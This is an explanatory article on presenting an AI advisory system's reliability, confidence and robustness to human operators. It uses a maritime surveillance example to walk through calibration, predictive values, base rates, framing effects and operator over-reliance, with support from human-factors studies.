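# How to Present an AI System's Reliability, Confidence and Robustness to Its Operators

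## What operators can be told about an AI system, and why presentation matters

An AI advisory system analyzes data and gives a finding or recommendation to a person, the operator, who decides what to do. Researchers have tested such systems with pathologists, air traffic controllers, pilots and military image analysts. The systems make mistakes, so operators need some idea of how far to trust the output. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, have researched this problem for about forty years, at first mostly with conventional automation and lately with machine-learning systems and language models.

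*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, brings together much of the older research. The Academies advise the American government on technical questions, and the Air Force Research Laboratory had asked them to examine the state of research on people and AI working together. A committee of 11 reviewed the literature and proposed 57 objectives for further research.

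### Reliability, confidence and robustness

A maritime surveillance operator is working a night shift. Her system combines radar, camera images and transponder signals (radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity and position) into one picture of the traffic off a stretch of coast. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called *sensor fusion*. The system flags a small contact as a probable smuggling boat, and the operator has only one patrol boat. Sending it would leave her with none for three hours, but if she keeps it in harbour and the flag is right, the smugglers will get their cargo ashore.

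Suppose that in trials the system classified 90 of every 100 contacts correctly. That figure is its *reliability*, which is how often a system is right over many cases of a stated kind. For tonight's contact, the display shows a score of 55%. This is the system's *confidence*, its own estimate of how likely its output is to be right in a single case. *Robustness* is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those of training and testing. The developers ran their trials in clear weather, but tonight there is fog, and the camera, which the system relies on heavily to tell a smuggler from a fisherman, shows only grey. These conditions are outside the system's *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which tests have shown it to work.

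So the system can have a good average, a low score for this contact and no test record in this weather, and the operator cannot work out any one of these facts from the other two. The 90% is an average from other nights. The 55% seems more relevant, but the model was trained without any fog, so fog may have made both the classification and the score unreliable. The operator would have the same reason to doubt a score of 95%.

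*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the surveillance system fell from 90% correct in clear weather to 63% in fog, its robustness to fog would be 0.7. Measuring this requires trials in fog, and the result would not show how the system performs in heavy rain. The paper uses "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and its measurements exclude deliberate attacks. A maritime operator needs the narrower sense of reliability given above, because she wants to know how often the flags are right. She also needs robustness to cover deception, because a smuggler can switch off a transponder or broadcast another ship's name.

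### Calibration, discrimination and framing

A confidence score helps the operator only if it is related to whether the system's outputs are correct. Two measures of this are calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the contacts it scores at 80% prove right. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate the system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

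How well a system's scores are calibrated doesn't determine how well they help an operator tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the system scored every contact at 90% and was right 90% of the time, its calibration would be perfect, but the operator would learn nothing about a particular contact beyond the accuracy rate in the trial report. If instead every right output scored 60% and every wrong one 55%, the scores would be poorly calibrated, but an operator who noticed the pattern could separate right from wrong without error.

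A common measure of discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues also use, pairs every right output with every wrong one and calculates how often the right one has the higher score. Perfect discrimination gives 1.0, and random scores give 0.5. For language models answering realistic factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports published values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At those values, the wrong answer scores at least as high as the right one in 15 to 30% of pairs. These figures can't be assumed to hold for a radar classifier, but they show why a developer's assurance that the scores are "well calibrated" is not enough, since the scores may still be poor at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

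*Framing* is presenting the same facts in different words or forms. "Right for 90 contacts in 100" and "wrong for 10 contacts in 100" give the surveillance operator the same information, but she may be slower to launch the boat after reading the second.

### Trust, reliance and situation awareness

*Reliance* is acting on the system's output, such as sending a patrol boat because the system flagged a contact. *Over-reliance* is following the output when it is wrong, such as sending the boat to spend three hours on a fisherman with a broken transponder. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the output when it is right, such as ignoring a correct flag so that a smuggler lands the cargo.

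Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can see and count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes them because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, for example when fog leaves an operator with little else to go on. *Trust calibration* means matching the operator's trust to what the system can do. An operator with well-calibrated trust relies on the system's flags on a clear afternoon and goes back to the raw radar track on a foggy night.

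High accuracy can hide over-reliance, as Raees and Papangelis point out. An operator who follows every output of a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, even though she accepts every one of its errors. A good accuracy figure also doesn't guarantee that people will use the advice. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time, but they were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. If the AI kept to its historical rate, they would have done far better by copying it. Each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of a participant adopting an AI answer that contradicted their own.

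*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley defined it this way in 1988, and the National Academies committee uses her definition. The surveillance operator perceives a contact without a transponder signal, understands that it is keeping clear of the shipping lane, and anticipates that it will reach the beach before dawn. She needs the same awareness of the AI system, including what data it has and how well it is handling the situation.

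Uncertainty enters at each of these stages. The committee adopts a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty in the data, in their interpretation, in the projection and in the decision. The radar return may be stale. The label "smuggler" may be wrong even if the radar is accurate. The boat may turn, and the patrol boat may arrive too late even if everything else was right. If the display shows only "55%", the operator can't tell which of these uncertainties it covers.

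### Why the operator is not an independent check

Organisations often accept an imperfect AI system on the understanding that a person will catch its errors. The arithmetic behind this looks good. The chance that both go wrong on the same contact is

P(both wrong) = P(system wrong) × P(operator wrong, given that the system is wrong).

Suppose the system is wrong about 10% of contacts, and the operator, working without it, would be wrong about 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of contacts. For the other 8% of contacts that the system gets wrong, the operator would disagree with it and could investigate.

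The National Academies committee rejects the independence assumed in this calculation, concluding that humans "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations". People tend to start from the system's answer and then gather evidence for or against it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The operator and system therefore work in series, with the system's output influencing the operator's judgement. Tonight's operator reads "probable smuggling boat" before looking at the radar track. A boat that has slowed down near the coast then looks as if it is waiting for a signal, whereas without the label it might have looked like somebody hauling nets.

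How much this matters depends on the second factor in the formula. The committee cites experiments in which the advice was wrong, and reports that people who received it were 30–60% more likely to err than people who received none. It is unclear from the wording whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. If it is relative, the operator's error rate rises from 20% to 26–32%, and the share of contacts on which both she and the system are wrong rises from 2% to about 3%. If it is in percentage points, her error rate rises to 50–80% and the joint figure to 5–8%. The difference matters a good deal for a safety case, but either way there are more uncaught errors than the calculation that assumed independence predicted. The committee also cites a 1995 study by Kibbe and McDowell, in which image analysts using an automatic target recogniser rarely did better than the analysts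 alone or the recogniser alone.

Most of that evidence is decades old. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for the same effect with a current kind of AI and 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside the image. A simple way to express the pull of such advice is the weight of advice:

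w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. An expert who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would have a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression model built on the same idea and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. In about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone went wrong with faulty AI advice. With weeks between the two estimates, some of those reversals may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice.

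One fair objection to calling this a bias is that people who receive sound, independent advice ought to move towards it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a weight of about one half as generally rational, and people in earlier advice-taking experiments moved only about 30% of the way. The AI also improved the pathologists' performance overall. The committee's argument still holds in the narrower form that matters for display design, which is that advice can improve decisions on average and still leave people poor at judging when it is wrong.

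A surveillance operator has only minutes to assess a contact closing on the coast, and time pressure seems to worsen overreliance on AI, though the evidence is uneven. The pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their wrong reversals were no more frequent, but were further from the correct answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) also cites earlier work in which people anchored more on AI advice when they had less time to decide, but Rosbach and colleagues mention one study in which people under time pressure relied less on automation.

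### Two findings that set the design task

If operators base their judgement on what the system shows them, the way it presents that information affects their decisions. The National Academies committee found that decision quality was significantly affected by the number of options offered, whether the person or the AI generated them, who went first, and how the advice was formatted or framed. It adds that the decision maker and the designer may both fail to notice these effects. This is plausible because the operator sees only one version of the display and cannot know what she would have done with another. The designer can find out only by testing both versions with operators and comparing their decisions.

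The committee also reviewed studies of displays that showed the system's uncertainty. It found conflicting effects on trust and workload, and concluded that how best to determine and present reliability or confidence still needed research. It also called for research on brittleness, its word for a system being at or near the limits of its operating envelope, particularly where the system cannot detect those limits itself, as in the fog example.

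It is still unclear how best to help people judge when to rely on an AI system. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. By contrast, the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) matched the wording of explanations to the language model's actual confidence, and people's confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely. Perhaps hedging helps only when it varies with the real chance of error. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments that tried to improve reliance and counted seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies in their review used novices, so there is even less evidence to guide designers who build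 for professional watchkeepers.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association with more than 3,000 members, raised the same concern in its October 2023 policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. The society warns that people anchor on AI recommendations and that the effect varies with format and framing. The statement cites the National Academies report and much of the same research, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It also lists what users should see during operation: whether the AI can handle the current and upcoming situation, its mode and its assessment of the situation, the reliability of its sensors and data, and its confidence. The surveillance operator would see a warning about the fog, the label on the contact, the state of the camera and the 55% confidence figure. In March 2026, in *The AI Danger In the Making*,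 the society urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical applications unless it meets conditions that include this kind of transparency. Neither statement specifies what the display should look like.

Design begins with the overall reliability figure and a check of the confidence scores, because a display cannot correct wrong numbers. Designers then decide whether and how to show confidence in each individual case, and whether to recommend an action or only describe the situation. Next, they decide how to present the state of the fused sensor data and how to warn operators about untested conditions. Finally, they test the whole display with the people who will use it.

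## Choosing and wording the overall reliability figure

A developer can summarise one trial of a classifier in several ways. For the surveillance system, "90% accurate", "finds 90% of smugglers" and "one flag in three is right" may all be true at once. An operator who reads only one of these may send the boat too often or too rarely. The figure she needs depends on what she has to decide, so the designer should identify that decision before choosing a figure.

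### The probability at which sending the boat is worthwhile

The operator can send the boat or keep it in harbour, and either choice can be a mistake. Call the cost of a needless trip C_FA (FA stands for false alarm) and the cost of ignoring a contact that needed inspection C_miss. Let p be the probability that the contact needs inspection. If she sends the boat, her expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FA, because the trip is wasted only when the contact is harmless. If she keeps it in harbour, her expected loss is p × C_miss. Sending the boat is the better choice when

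(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. If a needless trip is a loss of 1 unit and a missed smuggler is a loss of 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. The operator should then send the boat to any contact with more than a 10% chance of needing inspection, even if most of these trips find only a fisherman.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other. Acting whenever something is "more likely than not" is correct only if both mistakes are equally bad. The ratio can also change during a shift. A needless trip uses fuel and crew time and leaves the coast without a boat for three hours, which is worse on a busy night. If this doubles the harm of a needless trip to 2 units, the threshold rises to 2/11, or 18%. The managers of the service should set these values, since a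 display designer is in no position to decide how many needless trips are justified to catch one smuggler.

### A 90% accurate system whose alerts are mostly wrong

Suppose the system assesses 1,000 contacts, of which 50 need inspection. That 5% is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. The system correctly flags 90% of the 50 and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 950.

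| | Needs inspection | Does not need inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 contacts (45 + 855), so it is 90% accurate. But its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right, is only 45 of 140, or 32%. This is low because harmless boats greatly outnumber smugglers, so the 10% of harmless boats it flags by mistake (95) are more than the 90% of smugglers it catches (45). The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged contacts that are harmless, is 855 of 860, or 99.4%. The other 5 are smugglers the system missed.

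If the operator knows only that the system is 90% accurate, she may well assume that a flag is 90% likely to be right. After a week of inspecting fishermen, she might conclude that the system is broken, even though it is working as it did in the trial.

If she learns instead that two flags in three are wrong, she might stop sending the boat. That would also be a mistake, because 32% of flags are correct, more than three times the 10% threshold. Answering all 140 alerts means 95 needless trips, while ignoring them all means missing 45 smugglers, which is as bad as 405 needless trips (45 × 9). The managers don't need an exact ratio, because answering the alerts is better whenever a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a needless trip (95 divided by 45). She is also right to leave the unflagged contacts alone, since only 0.6% of them need inspection.

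Accuracy can also mislead buyers. A system that never flagged anything would find no smugglers, but it would be 95% accurate because it would be right about 950 contacts in 1,000. At the costs above, it would lose 450 units, while the 90% accurate system would lose 140 (95 for the needless trips and 45 for the five misses).

### Which figure each decision needs

| Decision | Figure needed | Value in the example |
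|---|---|---|
| Whether to send the boat to a flagged contact | Positive predictive value | 45 of 140 (32%) |
| Whether to leave an unflagged contact alone | Share of unflagged contacts that need inspection | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| Whether the system finds enough smugglers to be worth buying | Hit rate, the share of contacts needing inspection that it flags | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| How many boats and crews the service needs | Alerts per 1,000 contacts | 140, of which 95 are needless |

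The operator needs the figures for flagged and unflagged contacts on her screen, while the hit rate and the number of alerts are mainly for managers. At three hours a trip, 140 alerts take 420 hours of boat time, 285 of them on harmless contacts. If the service has fewer than 420 hours, the operator can't answer every alert, even though each one would justify a trip on its own. She then has to rank the alerts, which requires information about each case as well as an overall figure.

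One number can't cover both flagged and unflagged contacts, because following an alert and staying idle without one are different behaviours. Human-factors researchers often call the first *compliance* and the second *reliance*. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than acting on the system's output in general. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the two behaviours are somewhat independent and are affected by different factors. An operator may therefore respond to every alert and still waste time checking contacts that the system has classified as harmless.

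The operator also has other evidence, such as the radar track and her knowledge of the coast, and she can use the predictive values to work out how strong it must be to overrule the system. A flagged contact has odds of 45 to 95 of needing inspection, about 0.47, and the 10% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, about 0.11. To justify keeping the boat in harbour, she would need evidence more than 4.3 times as likely to come from a harmless vessel as from a smuggler. An unflagged contact has odds of 5 to 855, so to justify sending the boat she would need evidence more than 19 times as likely to come from a smuggler as from a harmless vessel.

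*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* uses this kind of difference to measure trust. The further apart the two cutoffs a person applies to their own evidence, the more weight they are giving the system. The calculation assumes that the operator's evidence is separate from the system's. If she sees a suspicious boat in a camera image that the system has already analysed, she is partly counting the same evidence twice.

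### How the base rate changes the figure

If the hit rate is h, the share of harmless contacts flagged by mistake is f and the base rate is b, then

positive predictive value = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

The developers can measure h and f in a trial, but b depends on where and when the service uses the system. Suppose they had tested it on equal numbers of smugglers and harmless boats to get plenty of examples of each. In that trial, 90% of the flags would have been right. With the same hit rate and rate of mistaken flags, only 32% would be right on a coast where 5% of contacts need inspection. If only 1% need inspection, 1,000 contacts produce 9 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so about 8% of flags are right. This is below the 10% threshold, so the operator should keep the boat in harbour unless she has other evidence against the contact. The same applies at any base rate below about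 1.2%.

The service therefore has to estimate its own base rate and revise the displayed figure when traffic changes. Its inspection data will be biased, because the boat goes mostly to flagged contacts and the smugglers the system misses never appear in the records. Inspecting a few unflagged contacts at random would correct for this, but slowly. With 5 misses among 860 unflagged contacts, finding one would take about 170 random inspections on average.

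The size of the trial matters too. The National Academies committee observes that users typically have no way to understand the practical confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values) of AI-based recommendations. For 45 correct alerts in 140, a standard 95% interval for the predictive value runs from about 25% to 40%. The whole range is above the 10% threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision and "about a third" is precise enough for the display. If the interval had included the threshold, the service would have needed a larger trial to tell operators whether flags generally justify a trip.

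People often confuse the hit rate with the predictive value. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) repeats a standard medical example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Psychologists call giving too little weight to the base rate, here 1%, *base-rate neglect*. The paper also cites research in which physicians gave the test's hit rate when asked for the probability of disease, so professional training doesn't reliably prevent the error.

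### An experiment with three kinds of figure

An operator who knew the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate could in theory work out the predictive values. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested whether it matters which figures people receive. They analysed data from 60 university students who used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in four photographs from the drones. The students could see only one display at a time, so each look at the photographs took time from the flying.

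An automated detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Students could accept its result or switch displays to check. Each ten-second trial was worth up to 10 points for flying and 5 for detection. Every student used a weaker detector for 50 trials and a stronger one for another 50. Threats appeared in 30% of trials.

The researchers gave one group the detector's overall success rate and another its two predictive values. A third group received the hit rate and the *correct rejection rate*, which is the share of threat-free cases in which the detector stays silent. Each cell in the table lists the weaker detector's result first.

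| Information given | Values shown (weaker; stronger) | Silences accepted without checking | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.58; 12.15 |
| Positive and negative predictive values | 54% and 92%; 78% and 97% | 84%; 91% | 10.97; 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.93; 11.38 |

All three groups used the same detectors, but with the weaker one, the students who knew the predictive values accepted its silence about twice as often as the other two groups. Those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest total scores. They probably had trouble using the figures rather than understanding them, because before the experiment every student had practised calculating the assigned figures from an example until the answer was right. To judge how far to trust a silence, they had to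 combine both rates with the base rate while flying, and the researchers had not given them the base rate.

The type of figure made no significant difference to how much students said they trusted the detector, or to how often they relied on the detector alone to report a threat. Detection accuracy also hardly differed between the groups, at 84–86% with the weaker detector and 90–91% with the stronger. The differences in total score came mainly from flying the drones. Students who knew that the detector was usually right when it gave no alert spent less time checking photographs and more time keeping the drones level. The surveillance operator would similarly have more time for flagged contacts, because she would know that she could leave the unflagged ones alone.

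Giving participants the overall accuracy worked better in this experiment than the smuggling example would suggest. The accuracy group had a higher total score than the hit-rate group, and the paper reports no significant difference in score between the accuracy and predictive-value groups. But the base rate was 30%, so the stronger detector's 90% accuracy was fairly close to its 78% positive predictive value, whereas the figures in the smuggling example are 90% and 32%. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help more when threats are rarer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

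Their standard for good behaviour is open to question. They argue that the ideal student would have accepted about 92% of the weaker detector's silences, because 92% of them were right. But students couldn't tell which silences were wrong without checking. If all silences look alike, checking is worth the lost flying time either for every one or for none, so the ideal acceptance rate is nearer 0% or 100%.

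The same problem arises in the paper's example of an airport scanner that correctly identifies 95% of dangerous bags and 95% of harmless ones. If 1% of bags contain a threat, 16% of alarms are genuine. Du and colleagues say that, leaving aside the consequences of missing a threat, an officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But the officer can't know which 16, and should check all 100 because lives are at stake. These objections don't undermine the comparison between groups, since the hit-rate group scored worst whatever the ideal amount of checking was.

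Earlier experiments that Du and colleagues reviewed mostly fit their results:

- In a 2009 study by Wang and colleagues, people used an aid for telling friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Knowing the positive predictive value had a positive effect on their trust and reliance.
- Walliser and colleagues (2016) had people supervise four drones with automatic target recognition. Those who knew the overall rate of correct identification chose better strategies and performed better.
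- Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) described an aid's hit rate as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" and found no evident benefit compared with an earlier study in which people had no such information.

The study closest to maritime surveillance is less encouraging. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) asked people to find targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display indicated how likely each return was to be a target, but they did not seem to improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

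### Two advisers with the same accuracy

A single accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes a system makes. Von Felten and colleagues created two AI advisers that made different kinds of mistakes and had 46 people in the United Kingdom use both. Participants read a list of symptoms and chose between the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. They did this 60 times with each adviser.

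The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on data dominated by one disease (*class imbalance*), with dengue making up about 90% of the cases. The unbalanced model was 95% accurate on its training data, and a buyer who saw only the training figures would have chosen it. On a separate test set, it was only 73% accurate, compared with 82% for the balanced model.

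The researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model, so both were right half the time. Participants still followed the balanced model more often. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. The researchers suggest that people noticed the unbalanced model constantly diagnosing dengue and largely stopped following its advice, even when it was correct.

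Participants rejected much of the unbalanced model's good advice but still picked up some of its bias. Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by about 20%, whereas the unbalanced model's advice raised those odds by more than half. With the unbalanced model, participants also became more likely over time to choose dengue before seeing any advice. All participants had read that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

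The base-rate findings are harder to interpret. Before any advice, the odds of choosing dengue rather than a cold were 0.63, which von Felten and colleagues take as a sign that people were not neglecting the base rate. But 0.63 is extremely high for a disease with six cases in Europe. The balanced set also contained equal numbers of the three diseases, so the cases on the screen didn't match the base rates participants had read. Participants could reasonably have concluded, over time, that the description was wrong.

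The practical lesson is to give a separate predictive value for each label the system can produce. The surveillance system might be right about most contacts it labels "fishing boat" but only a third of those it labels "smuggler". An average of the two figures would understate the reliability of the first label and overstate that of the second. The experiment shows that two advisers with the same accuracy can affect their users quite differently, but it doesn't prove that separate figures would help, because participants did not know how the researchers had trained either model.

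### Gain and loss wording

After choosing a figure, the designer must decide how to word it. Psychologists distinguish between two kinds of framing that apply here. *Attribute framing* describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms, such as "32 of 100 flags are right" or "68 of 100 flags are wrong", and can change what the operator thinks of the system. *Goal framing* is aimed at what she does, and describes either the gain from acting or the loss from not acting. Her instructions might read "answering the flags stops 45 of every 50 smugglers" or "ignoring the flags lets 45 more smugglers land".

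A change of wording does the most harm when it changes a decision in which one option is clearly better. When 32% of flags are right, holding the boat back leads to an average loss about 2.2 units greater per alert than sending it. If only 12% were right, just above the threshold, the difference would be about 0.2 units. Wording that persuades operators to ignore alerts that are right about a third of the time would therefore do much more harm than wording that changes a close decision.

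There is little direct evidence on the wording of reliability figures. The National Academies committee notes that Banbury and colleagues found framing effects in 1998, but its report doesn't give their size or direction. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested success and failure wording with 30 people in a driving simulator. They expected the failure wording to have more influence because it suggests a possible loss, in this case a collision with a pedestrian.

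Each participant made 16 short trips in a simulated self-driving car. Before each trip, a message such as "The system has a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "The system has a relatively low chance of driving task failure" appeared for five seconds. As the car approached a junction in fog, the system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and recommended braking or driving on. The participant had seven seconds to choose. The recommendations were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group.

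The wording had no significant effect on whether participants followed the recommendation, how quickly they responded or how reliable they thought the system was. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.56 after the failure wording and 3.47 after the success wording, although positive wording would normally be expected to produce more trust. The difference was not statistically significant.

Wording had little chance to affect the results of this experiment, because participants could see the junction for themselves and made the right choice in 98% of trials. The three groups followed the recommendations 100%, 76% and 52% of the time, almost exactly as often as the system was right, which suggests that they relied on what they saw on the road. The surveillance operator can't see whether a distant boat is carrying contraband, so she has to depend more on what she knows about the system.

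The design had other limits. Everyone in the 100% group followed every recommendation, so their compliance could not vary with the wording. Each participant read both versions repeatedly and may have realised that they meant the same thing. The messages also used phrases such as "relatively high" without numbers. With only ten people at each level of reliability, the experiment can't rule out a small effect. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that wording matters less when people can easily check the answer, but they don't show that a designer can ignore wording when checking takes a boat three hours.

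### Descriptions given before the first alert

Operators usually hear about a system before they use it, perhaps in training or from the supplier. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated automation more favourably after a description that stressed its capabilities than after a more modest one. A more favourable rating doesn't mean that people used the automation better.

Simply providing a figure can also raise trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people using an automated target recognition system trusted it more if they knew its false-alarm rate. But trust did not differ between low and high rates. Overall reliability was the same at both rates, so equal trust may have been reasonable. The higher trust among people who knew the rate is harder to justify, since the system was no better for them.

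Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar result in a 2002 experiment, which Du and colleagues describe. Participants used an aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 slides. Afterwards, those who learned how many errors the aid had made rated it more highly than those who did not. They may have imagined a worse record, or they may have found openness about errors reassuring. A service therefore can't assume that publishing an error rate will make its operators more cautious.

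Explaining how the system works may be more useful than praising it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that instructions describing simple features of the automation's algorithm appeared to substantially improve the joint performance of people and automation. It also found only a modest correlation between people's trust and how often they followed the automation. Operators of the surveillance system, for example, could learn from the instructions that the software relies mainly on the camera to tell smugglers from fishermen. They would then have a reason to be careful in fog, which a brochure calling the system "highly accurate" wouldn't give them.

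### Stating both sides of the figure

The simplest protection against a one-sided frame is to state both sides. The display or the operator's reference card could read:

"In clear weather on this coast, about 32 of every 100 flagged contacts need inspection and 68 do not. Of every 100 unflagged contacts, fewer than 1 needs inspection."

This wording gives the operator the predictive values, so she doesn't have to work them out from a hit rate and a base rate during a shift. It also uses counts. Du and colleagues gave their participants percentages but acknowledge earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts of cases. Von Felten and colleagues point out that counts can still leave people with mental arithmetic to do, but here the designer has already done it.

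None of these experiments tested a sentence that gives both sides, so the case for it is inferred from related findings. One side still has to come first, and the larger number may attract more attention wherever it appears. An operator who mainly notices the 68 might keep the boat in harbour. The display should therefore give the service's rule next to the counts, for example "Send the boat if at least 10 in 100 such contacts would need inspection". The designer can then test whether operators make the same decisions when the order of the two sides is reversed.

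The words "in clear weather on this coast" are as important as the numbers. On tonight's foggy shift, the display should clearly show that the counts don't apply.

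## Checking that the system's confidence scores can be believed

The counts on the operator's reference card describe flagged contacts as a group. For a single contact, she has only the confidence score, and a figure such as 55% looks precise whether or not anyone has tested it. Before operators see the scores, developers can test them on trial contacts whose true nature they already know.

### Drawing up a calibration table

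The developers sort the trial contacts into groups with similar scores, called *bins*, and count how many of the system's classifications in each bin were right. The 1,000 contacts from the clear-weather trial might give this table:

| Average score | Contacts | Right | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 5 points |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
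| 99% | 800 | 775 | 97% | 2 points |

The system still classifies about 900 of the 1,000 contacts correctly, but its scores are too high in every bin. Of the 100 contacts scored 90%, it classified only 70 correctly, while a well-calibrated system would have classified about 90 correctly. Scores that are too high show *overconfidence*, and scores that are too low show *underconfidence*. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a 95% interval for 70 right out of 100 runs from about 60% to 79%. If the bin had held only 10 contacts, with 7 right, the interval would have run from about 35% to 93%, and the developers couldn't have ruled out that the 90% score was accurate.

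The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

In this formula, n_m is the number of contacts in bin m and n is the total. The 90% bin contributes (100 / 1,000) × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.02, and the four bins together give about 0.05, or 5 points. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) also lists the *maximum calibration error*, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 20 points for this table. The average is much lower because 800 easy contacts dominate it, but the operator needs the score most for the other 200.

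The table can also hide a difference between labels. Nearly all the system's errors in this trial were mistaken flags. Suppose the 90% bin contained 40 flagged contacts, 12 of them correctly flagged, and 60 unflagged ones, 58 of them harmless. A flag with a score of 90% would then be right only 30% of the time. The developers should therefore make a separate table for each label.

### Why good calibration is not enough

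A system that gives every contact a score of 70% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't help an operator with one boat choose between five flagged contacts. Its AUROC, the measure of discrimination that compares pairs of right and wrong outputs, is only 0.5. A developer could bring almost any system's ECE close to zero by replacing each score with the average accuracy, but this would remove any information the scores gave about individual contacts. A buyer should therefore ask for both ECE and AUROC.

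The *Brier score* is sensitive to both bad calibration and bad discrimination. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The system that always gives 70% gets 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system that scored its right answers at 95% and its wrong ones at 5% would get 0.0025. The Brier score is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show which of the two faults caused a poor result.

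### Correcting the scores

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the system. They use *held-out data* (cases with known answers that were not used in training) to find a rule for converting raw scores into corrected ones. Training cases are unsuitable because a system is usually more accurate on them than on new cases.

The simplest common method is *temperature scaling*. For a choice between two labels, a neural network first computes a number z, called a *logit*, and converts it into a probability. Temperature scaling divides every z by the same number t before the conversion:

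corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/t))

If t is greater than 1, all the scores move towards 50%. A score of 90% corresponds to z = 2.20 and a score of 70% to z = 0.85, so t = 2.20 / 0.85, or about 2.6, would correct the 90% bin. The same t would change 55% to 52% and 80% to 63%, close to the observed 50% and 60%. But it would reduce 99% to 85%, although the system was right about 97% of those contacts. In practice, developers choose the t that best fits all the held-out cases, which for this system would be a compromise between the bins.

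*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the raw score rises, so it could convert the four scores to 50%, 60%, 70% and 97%. However, it can fit chance patterns in a small data set. Nizri and colleagues found it the best of several methods for two neural networks. It reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for a model that forecasts rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for a model of loan repayment, and accuracy hardly changed. Neither method improves discrimination much, because both keep the contacts in the same order, apart from ties.

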